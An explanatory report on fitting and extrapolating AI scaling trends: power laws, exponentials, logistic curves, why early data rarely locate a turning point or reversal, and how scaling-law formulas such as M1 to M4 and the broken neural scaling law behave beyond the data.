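# Extrapolating non-linear AI scaling trends when no reversal has been observed

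## What does it mean to extrapolate a scaling trend, and what counts as a reversal?

A scaling trend is the relation between how well AI systems perform and some quantity that grows from one system to the next. Researchers plot performance against the number of parameters in a model (the numbers adjusted during training), the amount of text in its training data, the computation used to train it, or its release date. To extrapolate the trend, forecasters fit a curve to the points and extend it past the largest or newest model to predict the performance of one that nobody has built.

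Performance can mean either pretraining loss or downstream performance. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3. Some researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 10 in this example. Lower is better for both. *Downstream performance* is the score on a task that people care about, such as the share of maths problems a model gets right, and higher is better.

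The meaning of a bend in a trend also depends on the horizontal axis. For graphs against compute, researchers like to train a family of models with one recipe, so that only the scale changes. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses one such family, the Delphi models, which range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The largest took more than 30,000 times as much compute as the smallest. A graph against release dates also reflects everything else that changed over time, including budgets and training methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index of AI capabilities to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new recipe can produce a bend like that even if the old relation between compute and performance still holds.

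### Fitting a curve and extending it

A fit splits each measurement into a mathematical function of the horizontal quantity and a leftover random error. NIST's *Process Modeling*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, writes this in the general form

y = f(x) + error

The researcher picks the functional form f, such as a straight line. A program then looks for the constants in the formula (for a line, the slope and intercept), most often by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The procedure returns the best-fitting member of that family, but it does not check whether another family would have been a better choice. For example, if the researcher picks a line and the points lie on an arc, the program will still return a line.

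Interpolation estimates values between measured points, while extrapolation estimates values outside their range. Extrapolation is riskier because measured points constrain the curve on only one side. University of Texas at Austin's *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* illustrates this with men's best times in the 100-metre sprint from 2001 to 2009. The trend before 2006 would have predicted slower times for 2008 and 2009 than the actual ones, while the trend of 2008 and 2009 would have predicted absurdly fast times for 2013. AI forecasters often extrapolate much further. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted curves to models trained with at most 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps used to measure compute) and predicted results for a model trained with a thousand times as many.

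### Three families of curves

Three functional forms do most of the work in this field. The numbers in the tables below are invented, to show the shapes.

A **power law** has the formula y = a + b·x^(−c). Loss usually follows one. The constant a is a floor that no amount of scale gets below, and c sets how fast the curve falls towards it. For language models trained on more data with more parameters, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, give values of c between about 0.05 and 0.1, which is slow. With a = 1.5, b = 2 and c = 0.1:

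| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss y | Distance to floor, y − 1.5 | log10 of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 1.59 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining distance.

An **exponential** has the formula y = A·e^(rt), where t is usually time. It multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval. With A = 1.5 and a doubling every year:

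| Year t | y | Gain over two years | log10 y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | | 0.18 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 96 | 72 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 384 | 288 | 2.58 |

A **logistic curve**, or sigmoid, has the formula y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). It starts out like an exponential with growth rate r, passes half its ceiling K at time m, and levels off. With K = 100, m = 6 and the same early growth rate as the exponential above:

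| Year t | y | Gain over two years | Growth factor over two years | log10 y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | | | 0.19 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 3.4 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 94.1 | 14.1 | 1.2 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 98.5 | 4.3 | 1.05 | 1.99 |

### "Linear" depends on the axes

Unlike an ordinary axis, a logarithmic axis spaces values by their ratio rather than their difference, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100.

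Taking logarithms of the exponential gives ln y = ln A + rt, a straight line in t. So an exponential is straight on a graph with a log scale on the vertical axis only, and the last column of its table climbs by 0.60 every two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, because the logarithm puts progress on a roughly linear scale.

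Calling a trend "non-linear" tells the reader little unless the axes are named, because the same trend can be curved on one set of axes and straight on another. The power law can be written as log(y − a) = log b − c·log x, so it is a straight line on logarithmic axes if the forecaster first subtracts the floor a. Without the subtraction, the line flattens as y approaches a. The logistic curve can be written as ln(y / (K − y)) = r(t − m), so plotting the left-hand side against time also gives a straight line.

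### Slowdown, inflection point, plateau and reversal

People use these words almost interchangeably when they argue about whether AI progress has "turned". They mean different things.

In a **slowdown**, each step brings less improvement than the last. The power law in the table slows down from the first step, with successive tenfold increases in compute cutting the loss by 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.21. Yet the losses form a straight line on log-log axes once the floor is subtracted. A report of diminishing returns and a report that the scaling law still holds may therefore both be correct about the same models.

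An **inflection point** is where a curve starts bending the other way. The logistic curve above has one in year 6. Its yearly gains grow until then and shrink afterward. Progress is fastest at the inflection point, and half of the total rise is still to come, so a trend can be past its inflection point and still have much of its rise left.

On a log scale, the slope of the same curve is the growth rate, r(1 − y/K), which starts near r and falls as y rises. The bend (the second derivative of ln y) is −r²·(y/K)·(1 − y/K). This is always negative, so the curve bends downward throughout and has no inflection point. The growth factors in the table accordingly decline from the first row on. A claim that the inflection has passed therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on AI. From the same data, an analyst using an ordinary graph sees acceleration until year 6, while one using a log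 graph sees deceleration from year 0.

The choice of horizontal axis can also create or remove an inflection point. Researchers often fit accuracy as a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, as van Adrichem and colleagues do, which gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic compute axis. If the curve runs from 0 to 100% and takes at least an 81-fold increase in compute to climb from 10% to 90%, it has no inflection point on an ordinary compute axis, where its slope decreases throughout. (At exactly 81-fold, the odds of a correct answer are proportional to compute, so accuracy is y = x / (x + k), where x is compute and k is a constant.) *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, a power law with an initial stretch of random guessing, which can have an inflection point on log-log axes but has none on ordinary ones.

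A **plateau** is a stretch where the curve is flat or nearly flat. Often this happens because scores are close to the highest the test allows. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models on which guessing earns 25%: GPT-3 got 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The last three scores look almost flat on an ordinary graph, but their distances from 93% are 6.6, 4.3 and 2.8 points. Each new model therefore closed about 35% of the remaining gap, and on a log scale of that gap the three points lie almost exactly on a line. Three points are too few to support a forecast, but they do show that flatness near a ceiling may be due to how progress is measured.

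A **trend reversal** occurs when a curve changes from rising to falling or from falling to rising. For a downstream score, a reversal would mean larger models begin to do worse than smaller ones, as happens on some inverse scaling tasks. For loss, where lower is better, it would mean the loss begins to rise. A *break* is a change from one power-law slope to another, and a reversal is a break in which the slope also changes sign.

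Unlike an inflection point, a reversal remains however the axes are rescaled. Switching to a log scale changes the spacing between values but not their order, so a larger model that scored lower on a linear scale still scores lower on a log scale. A reversal can still disappear under a different *measure* of performance or when the test is run again, since every score contains some random error and one model's low score may be due to that error.

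None of the three families above can reverse, because a power law, an exponential or a logistic curve always moves in one direction, whatever its fitted constants. Caballero and colleagues show this mathematically for the power law and several related functions. A forecaster who fits one of these curves will therefore predict no reversal regardless of the data, because the choice of curve has already ruled one out.

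### Why loss is smoother than task scores

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and it reflects partial progress. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, although it would still almost always guess wrong. These small improvements, summed over everything there is to learn about text, make a smooth curve. Anwar and colleagues report that power laws for total loss have held across many orders of magnitude of scale, but why they hold is still unsettled.

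Task scores are harsher because many tests give a point for a completely correct answer and nothing for a near miss. Many tasks also need several skills at once, so the chances of getting each part right multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p^10. This is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 3% when p is 0.7, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. If p improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The Delphi models show a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Their accuracy is indistinguishable from noise up to 10^22 FLOP and reaches 25.9% at 10^23.

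Tracking the probability of each step instead of the final score sometimes works. But according to Anwar and colleagues, this requires identifying the right smooth measure in advance, and for many capabilities nobody knows what the steps are.

Forecasting the loss and converting it into a score is not enough either. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data fall along a single curve from loss to capability, but that this curve varies wildly between tasks and does not always go in one direction. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases.

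### Who wants the forecasts

Developers want to extrapolate scaling trends because large training runs are expensive, and they would like to use small, cheap runs to decide how to design them. Evaluators want warning of dangerous capabilities. Some developers have published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. These thresholds are more useful if someone can predict roughly when a model will reach them. Anwar and colleagues see a danger in developers being able to predict that a larger model will be better overall, but not what in particular it will be able to do.

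Scaling trends concern governments and the public because some AI companies now talk of agreeing to pace development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a yardstick for shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting the company's own loss curve. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

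That omission may be large. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, about half of their recent progress would not show up on a loss curve.

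## Why do data from before a turning point say so little about where it lies?

A logistic curve slows because it approaches a ceiling. Early on, the ceiling has almost no effect on the measurements, so they contain almost no information about it.

For a logistic with ceiling K, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), the term e^(−r(t − m)) is much larger than 1 long before the midpoint m. Dropping the 1 leaves an exponential with growth rate r:

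E = K·e^(r(t − m))

Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − y/K

So the logistic is below the exponential by exactly the fraction y/K. At 1% of its ceiling it is 1% below, and at 5% it is 5% below.

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and has reached 5% of its ceiling. Then r is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 per month. Rearranging the formula gives the time left until the midpoint as ln(K/y − 1) / r, which is ln 19 / 0.173, or 17 months. The only sign of the slowdown this early is a 5% shortfall from exponential growth.

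A forecaster would see even less than that 5% shortfall, because nobody knows the exponential E in advance. The forecaster has to fit an exponential to the same data, which removes most of the shortfall. Suppose the data run from 1% to 5% of the ceiling, which takes nine and a half months. In that time the logistic's growth rate falls from 99% to 95% of r, and an exponential that doubles every 4.1 months, instead of every 4, stays within 0.4% of the logistic. If the data go back to 0.1% of the ceiling, the best exponential is still never more than about 1% off. But 34 months after the last measurement, the logistic is at 95% of its ceiling, while the exponential that doubles every 4.1 months is at more than 15 times the ceiling.

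### How widely the fitted ceiling scatters

Fitting a logistic instead of an exponential does not solve this problem, because the fit then has to estimate the ceiling from the same faint bend. The table shows the standard error of the fitted ceiling, which is roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true value. The first-order calculation behind it assumes 20 measurements, evenly spaced from 1% of the ceiling to the cut-off, each with an independent random error of 10%. It treats all three constants of the logistic as unknown.

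| Data end at | Midpoint (if y doubles every 4 months at first) | Standard error of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 12.7 months ahead | 262% |
| 30% of ceiling | 4.9 months ahead | 52% |
| 50% of ceiling | now | 24% |
| 70% of ceiling | 4.9 months ago | 13% |

An error as large as 262% means that the data put no useful upper limit on the ceiling. A pure exponential, which has no ceiling, would fit about as well.

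Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits to artificial data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. The resulting rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. That margin is about half the one in the table's 50% row, and nearly five times as many measurements would close the gap. By either estimate, the fit becomes useful only when the data reach about the inflection point, which is too late to forecast it.

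When less of the curve is available to fit, small changes in one constant produce large changes in another. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) revisits those simulations. In fits that used only the first 20% of the curve, a fitted growth rate about 10% lower could come with a fitted ceiling twice as high. This happens because the growth rate visible in the data is r(1 − y/K), so a high r with a low ceiling K gives nearly the same numbers as a slightly lower r with a much higher K.

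Logistic fits also tend to err in one direction. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs generally set the ceiling too low. Modis tried to correct for this by fitting several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, but a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. When they fitted logistic curves repeatedly to a simulated epidemic as it grew, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the epidemic reached its actual inflection point. A logistic fit showing that a growing trend is starting to slow about now is therefore weak evidence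 of a slowdown, because the method tends to give this result whether or not one is starting.

Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether outside knowledge helps. They took five noisy measurements of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they gave the program the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04, but the standard deviation rose to 0.19. Both results look better than the table would suggest, but the set-up made the task easier. The researchers set every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely and anything higher as impossible, which centred the program's starting guess on the true value. Forecasters of real trends rarely have such a range to start from.

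A curve that fits the existing data closely can still give unreliable extrapolations. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French COVID-19 cases in March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, meaning that the curve accounted for over 99% of the variation in the data, but the extrapolations were highly sensitive to the last data point.

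### A slowdown with or without a peak

The number of people currently infected in an epidemic is a better guide to trend reversals than a logistic curve, because it can peak and fall, whereas a logistic curve can only level off.

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Its model sorts people into groups (susceptible, infected, and recovered or dead) and adds a group for susceptible people in confinement, which people enter and leave at separate rates. After a lockdown begins, the growth rate of infections falls from its initial value towards a lower one. If the lower value is negative, cases peak and decline; if it is positive, they keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until the virus runs short of people to infect. The curve bends downward on a log graph in both cases, so the bend does not show which is happening.

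Whether cases peak can depend on a small difference in one rate. In one simulation, Castro and colleagues used typical values from their fit to Spanish data: each infected person infects 0.425 others a day, 2.1% of infected people recover or die each day, 6.2% of susceptible people enter confinement and 0.7% of confined people leave it. With these values, the lockdown never produces a peak, and in the long run cases double about every 31 days. If 0.3% of confined people left each day instead of 0.7%, cases would peak.

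The model, fitted to the real data up to March 29, matched the past well but gave only a 26% probability that cases would peak under the existing lockdown. Cases did peak, around April 18, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, which changed the rates that the model had estimated. The peak therefore doesn't show that the 26% was wrong. But a forecast can also fail because the turning point may depend on decisions that people have not yet made.

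Castro and colleagues repeated the fit on complete, error-free data generated by the model itself, using only the growing phase, and still found a wide range of possible futures. Bad data were therefore not the main cause of the uncertainty. The fit allowed for some measurement error, as any fit to real data must. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Even after a turning point has passed, it takes time to detect. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* looks back at the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had three turning points: an easing, a new escalation and a second easing. The paper's fitting procedure could have detected them 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened.

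### When the data contain no trace of the ceiling

If a process is truly logistic, early data contain a faint signal of where the turning point lies, and three exact measurements would be enough to work out the curve's three constants. But a real process may not be logistic, and in some processes the early data contain no such signal at all.

Sandberg and colleagues write growth in a more general form:

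rate of change of y = k·H(y)·y

Here k is the unhindered growth rate, and H is a damping factor that is 1 when nothing holds growth back and 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic with ceiling L, H = 1 − y/L, so the damping increases gradually from the start. Suppose instead that H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then declines to 0. The curve is still S-shaped, but its first part is exponential. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are then identical while y is below 0.5, so even infinitely many error-free measurements in that range could not distinguish them.

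Data from before a turning point can reveal little about where it lies when whatever will eventually limit growth has not yet started to act. The early buyers of a new technology may differ from everyone else, so their purchases don't show how many others will follow. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in which 10% of the population differed from the other 90%. In one, most of the larger group was immune, while in the other, none of it was, but people took ten days to become infectious. The two case counts were the same for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. An AI developer that will run out of new training text could be in a similar position, because the shortage may not have affected any of the models it has trained so far.

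A term that is zero up to the last measurement can be added to any curve without changing how well it fits the data. Depending on the term, the new curve can then keep rising, level off or reverse. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* applies this to the exponential, since one that fits the early data perfectly could be the first part of a sigmoid. Choosing between these curves requires something other than the fit. Formulas that allow for a break have the same problem, because we cannot locate a break from data it has not yet affected.

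This problem affects real AI forecasts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a different formula to METR's results for 15 of these models, released up to November 2025. Their formula multiplies an S-curve for the underlying models by a term containing a second S-curve, for reasoning. The two projections are similar until about July 2026, after which METR's climbs ever faster and the other levels off. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot rule out either.

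### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

According to Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, extrapolating beyond the range of the data requires additional assumptions to those that suffice within it. A forecaster can assume that one formula, such as a straight line or a logistic curve, holds everywhere. Weaker assumptions include that the curve keeps rising or that it repeats at regular intervals. The forecaster may also know something about the mechanism, such as a physical law.

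Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that the curve behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside. They express this assumption through derivatives (the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) and use Taylor's theorem to turn it into upper and lower limits on the curve. The range between these limits widens with distance from the data.

For example, suppose a test score stands at 60 and has always risen by 2 to 5 points a year. If the yearly gain stays within those limits, the score in three years will be between 66 and 75. That assumption also rules out a reversal, because it requires the score to rise by at least 2 points every year.

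Limiting the curvature instead of the slope allows for a reversal. Suppose the same score is now rising by 3 points a year, and that this yearly rise has never shrunk faster than 1 point per year or grown faster than 0.5 points per year. If those limits continue to hold, then in the worst case the rise shrinks to zero in three years, when the score is 64.5, and the score then starts to fall. The forecaster can therefore rule out a reversal for at least three years, but can't conclude that one will happen afterwards.

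The forecast limits are reliable only if future curvature stays within the observed range, and the observed data cannot confirm that it will. The logistic from the worked example violates this assumption. Up to 5% of the ceiling, the curve bends only upward on an ordinary graph, so a forecaster who relies on the assumption rules out the coming slowdown. With an early doubling time of four months and data that start at 1% of the ceiling, even the lower limit of the forecast would pass the true ceiling in less than five years.

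Still, this approach has an advantage over simply picking a curve because it makes the assumption explicit. People who disagree with a forecast can then argue about whether the slope or the curvature is likely to leave its past range.

### When more or better data help

Enough careful measurements from before a turning point would overcome the noise and show where it lies if the forecaster already knows the family of curves, the ceiling leaves some trace in the early data, and the errors are independent. Independent errors average out, and *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* acknowledges that enough points would then separate a logistic from an exponential.

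For the data in the table that end at 10% of the ceiling, though, cutting the standard error to 20% would take about 4,200 measurements instead of 20. METR's fit to leading models has only 15 points, one per model. Testing the same models more thoroughly would make each point more accurate, but it would not remove an error they all share, such as one caused by tasks that misrepresent the difficulty of long projects.

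Later data help far more than extra early data. In the same example, waiting about eight months, until the curve reaches 30% of its ceiling, improves the estimate as much as collecting about 30 times as many measurements before the 10% mark. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found something similar for Brazil's 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks, where the estimated final number of cases stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

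Outside knowledge can partly replace waiting for more data. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and in Brazil their numbers fall to a low level from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the researchers fixed its date in advance, the estimates of the outbreak's final size also converged as data came in, and were closer to the full-data estimate when the assumed date was closer to the real one. But outside knowledge may not remove all the uncertainty. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* uses theoretical models of diseases that pass directly between people, and concludes that an outbreak's final size can be highly uncertain even with perfect information about its overall parameters.

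Knowing the ceiling, even roughly, is especially useful for estimating when the midpoint will occur. In the worked example the midpoint was 17 months away. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the midpoint would be less than 31 months away, because a quantity growing this fast increases tenfold in just over 13 months. Both figures hold only if the growth rate is right and the curve is logistic.

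Some AI measures have a known ceiling, such as accuracy on an exam, which cannot exceed 100%. A forecaster can then fix K and estimate only the other two constants. The time horizon has no such limit, since tasks can always be longer. Until any slowdown in its growth is well under way, evidence about where it might level off must come from knowledge of what limits AI systems, such as the supply of chips or training data.

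## What does each fitting method assume about the part of the curve not yet seen?

When the data cannot show where a trend will bend, the choice of formula determines where the forecast bends. To extrapolate how performance changes with scale, researchers mostly choose among five formulas. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) labels three existing formulas M1 to M3 and proposes a fourth, M4. Caballero and colleagues then introduced the fifth, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL). In the table, y is a loss or an error rate, so lower is better, and x is a measure of scale such as compute or the amount of training data.

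| Form | Formula | Inflection point on ordinary axes? | Reversal? | Far beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law (M1) | y = b·x^(−c) | No | No | Falls towards zero |
| Power law plus constant (M2) | y = a + b·x^(−c) | No | No | Levels off at a |
| Shifted power law (M3) | y = a + b·(x + d)^(−c) | No | No | Levels off at a |
| M4 | (y − a) / (y₀ − y)^α = b·x^(−c) | Yes | No | Levels off at a |
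| BNSL | Given below | Yes | Yes | Keeps the slope of its last segment |

### Power laws with and without a floor

A pure power law implies that every tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the loss approaches zero. A language model's loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, but over a short range of data a curve with a floor looks almost the same as one without. The example power law from the start of this report has a floor of 1.5. A pure power law drawn through its losses at 1 and 100 units of compute is within 1% of its loss at 10 units, but 5% too low at 10,000 units and 14% too low at a million.

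The same error appears in real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests both formulas on Pythia, a family of open language models. A pure power law fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6%. For a second set of Pythia models, trained on text without duplicates, the error fell from 22% to 10%.

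The floor is hard to estimate, though, because a fast approach to a high floor looks much like a slow approach to a low one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted M2 to its error rate. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well, although a tenfold increase in data removes 42% of the remaining distance to the floor at −0.24 and 60% at −0.40. An exponent of −0.24 fitted the data best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples. They therefore argue that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it extrapolates instead of how well it fits.

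Even many small training runs may not determine a scaling law's floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares separate estimates of the same scaling law, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agree near the data, but their floors differ widely, and a long extrapolation depends mostly on the floor.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this matters for a forecast. They used the common version of M2 with separate terms for parameters and data:

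L = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·D^(−α₂)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss floor. For each of four published sets of training runs, a search found other curves with the same formula that fitted at least as well as the one the standard fitting procedure returned. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

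Some of that spread arose because the procedure did not always find the best fit, but better optimization would not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error but gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold. Their algorithm reports the whole range of near-best predictions instead of a single curve. This shows more of the uncertainty, but the range still covers only curves that follow the chosen formula.

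M1 and M2 also rule out any inflection point on ordinary axes. Their second derivative is b·c·(c + 1)·x^(−c−2), which is positive at every scale, so neither formula allows a late acceleration.

### Allowing for a flat start

Many error rates barely move at first, because small models perform at chance, and then drop. The shifted power law, M3, allows for this flat start by adding a constant d to the scale. While x is much smaller than d, x + d hardly changes, and neither does y. Once x is much larger than d, the curve is an ordinary power law. Some researchers shift 1/x instead, using y = b·(1/x + d)^c, which follows a power law at first and levels off later. The second derivative is positive in both versions, so neither can produce an inflection point on ordinary axes or describe a start in which each added unit of data helps more than the last.

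Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 to describe that kind of start too. They began with a weighted average of two error rates, y₀ for random guessing and a for the floor:

y = (γ·y₀ + a) / (1 + γ), where γ = b·x^(−c)

As scale increases, γ falls from a very large value toward zero, and y moves from near y₀ toward a. Rearranging gives (y − a) / (y₀ − y) = b·x^(−c), and raising the denominator to a power α gives M4.

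M4 reduces to M2 when its extra constant, α, is 0, and to a logistic curve in the logarithm of x when α is 1. The logistic curve has an inflection point on linear axes whenever c is greater than 1.

An M4 curve still cannot reverse. Solving its formula for x gives exactly one scale for each error rate between a and y₀, whereas a curve that fell and then rose would have the same error rate at two scales.

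Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the formulas on a simulated classification task in which a random 20% of the labels were wrong, so they knew the floor exactly. M2 was accurate only when all its data came from the final power-law stage, while M4 also worked with data from the flat start and the transition. On 72 real image-classification curves, M4 gave the best predictions in more than 70% of cases.

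The test used short extrapolations, since the researchers fitted the first half of each curve's range and predicted the second half. It also left out reversals caused by training too long on a small dataset. Some image models began to get worse for this reason, but the researchers counted only the training examples seen before their performance peaked.

A flat stretch of data could mean that the curve has reached its floor or that it has yet to take off, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The Delphi models' scores on school maths problems were flat up to 10^22 FLOP, and then rose. M2 can only represent a flat stretch as a floor. M4 can represent either case, but the flat data don't show which is correct.

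### The broken neural scaling law

BNSL joins several power laws end to end, with a smooth transition at each join:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the bracketed terms for all n breaks, from i = 1 to n, are multiplied together. The constants have these meanings:

- a is the limit that y approaches if it keeps falling.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is how steeply the first segment falls on log-log axes, once a is subtracted. It is 0 if the curve starts with a flat stretch of guessing.
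- dᵢ is the scale at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in steepness at that break.
- fᵢ is the width of the transition. A smaller value makes the break sharper.

The BNSL formula has 3 + 3n constants for n breaks, so one break requires six constants and three breaks require twelve. BNSL reduces to M2 when there are no breaks, and to the shifted power law M3 when c₀ = 0 and there is a single break of width f = 1. M3 therefore permits only one kind of break, a very gradual one.

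After j breaks, the curve falls with steepness c₀ + c₁ + … + cⱼ, or rises if this total is negative. A break is a reversal when it changes the sign of the total. For example, an error rate with c₀ = 0.3 falls at first. If the first break has c₁ = −0.5, the total becomes −0.2 and the error rate starts to rise.

#### How visible is a break before it happens?

For a single break with a slope change of 1, the bracketed term shows how much the break has already lowered the curve, measured from its floor:

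| Scale reached | f = 0.2 (sharp) | f = 0.5 | f = 1 (gradual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the break's scale | 0.0002% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Half of it | 0.6% | 11% | 33% |
| At the break | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| Ten times past it | 90% | 90% | 91% |

The three breaks have nearly the same effect in the end, but they differ greatly in how much they change the curve beforehand. At a tenth of the scale where the break occurs, the gradual break changes the curve by 9%, while the sharp one changes it by two parts in a million, far less than the random variation between training runs.

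Even that 9% difference mostly disappears after refitting, as the logistic's early shortfall from an exponential did. Over data from a thousandth to a tenth of the break's scale, a plain power law with a slightly steeper slope stays within about 2% of the broken one.

#### How well BNSL extrapolates

Caballero and colleagues compared BNSL with other formulas on the benchmark from the M4 paper, fitting each formula to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. BNSL gave the best extrapolation on 69.44% of the vision tasks, compared with 13.89% for M4, the next best. On language tasks, BNSL was best 75% of the time, and no other formula exceeded 10%.

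In most of these tests, however, the fitted points lay on both sides of a break. The tests therefore show that BNSL can extrapolate a curve once a break has begun, which the simpler formulas often fail to do, but not that it can predict the next break. Distance alone does not explain this limit, since one successful extrapolation in the paper went more than 100,000 times beyond the largest fitted scale.

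With enough breaks, BNSL can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a close fit is not evidence that it is the right formula. They suggest holding out the few largest-scale points in the fitting data and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts them. This method can find breaks within the data, but beyond the last point the formula continues its final slope.

Fitting each additional break also requires more data. For some language tasks, Caballero and colleagues fitted results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and accurately predicted the result for the eighth. For many other tasks, seven points were too few because of large random variation between training runs.

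### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues also looked for the earliest point at which BNSL could predict a sharp break. They trained a very small language model to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. To reduce noise, they averaged the results of training from more than 1,000 random starting points at each size.

The error fell slowly until about 415 training examples, then much faster. BNSL extrapolated the curve accurately only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past this break. The largest training set was just 1.4 times that size.

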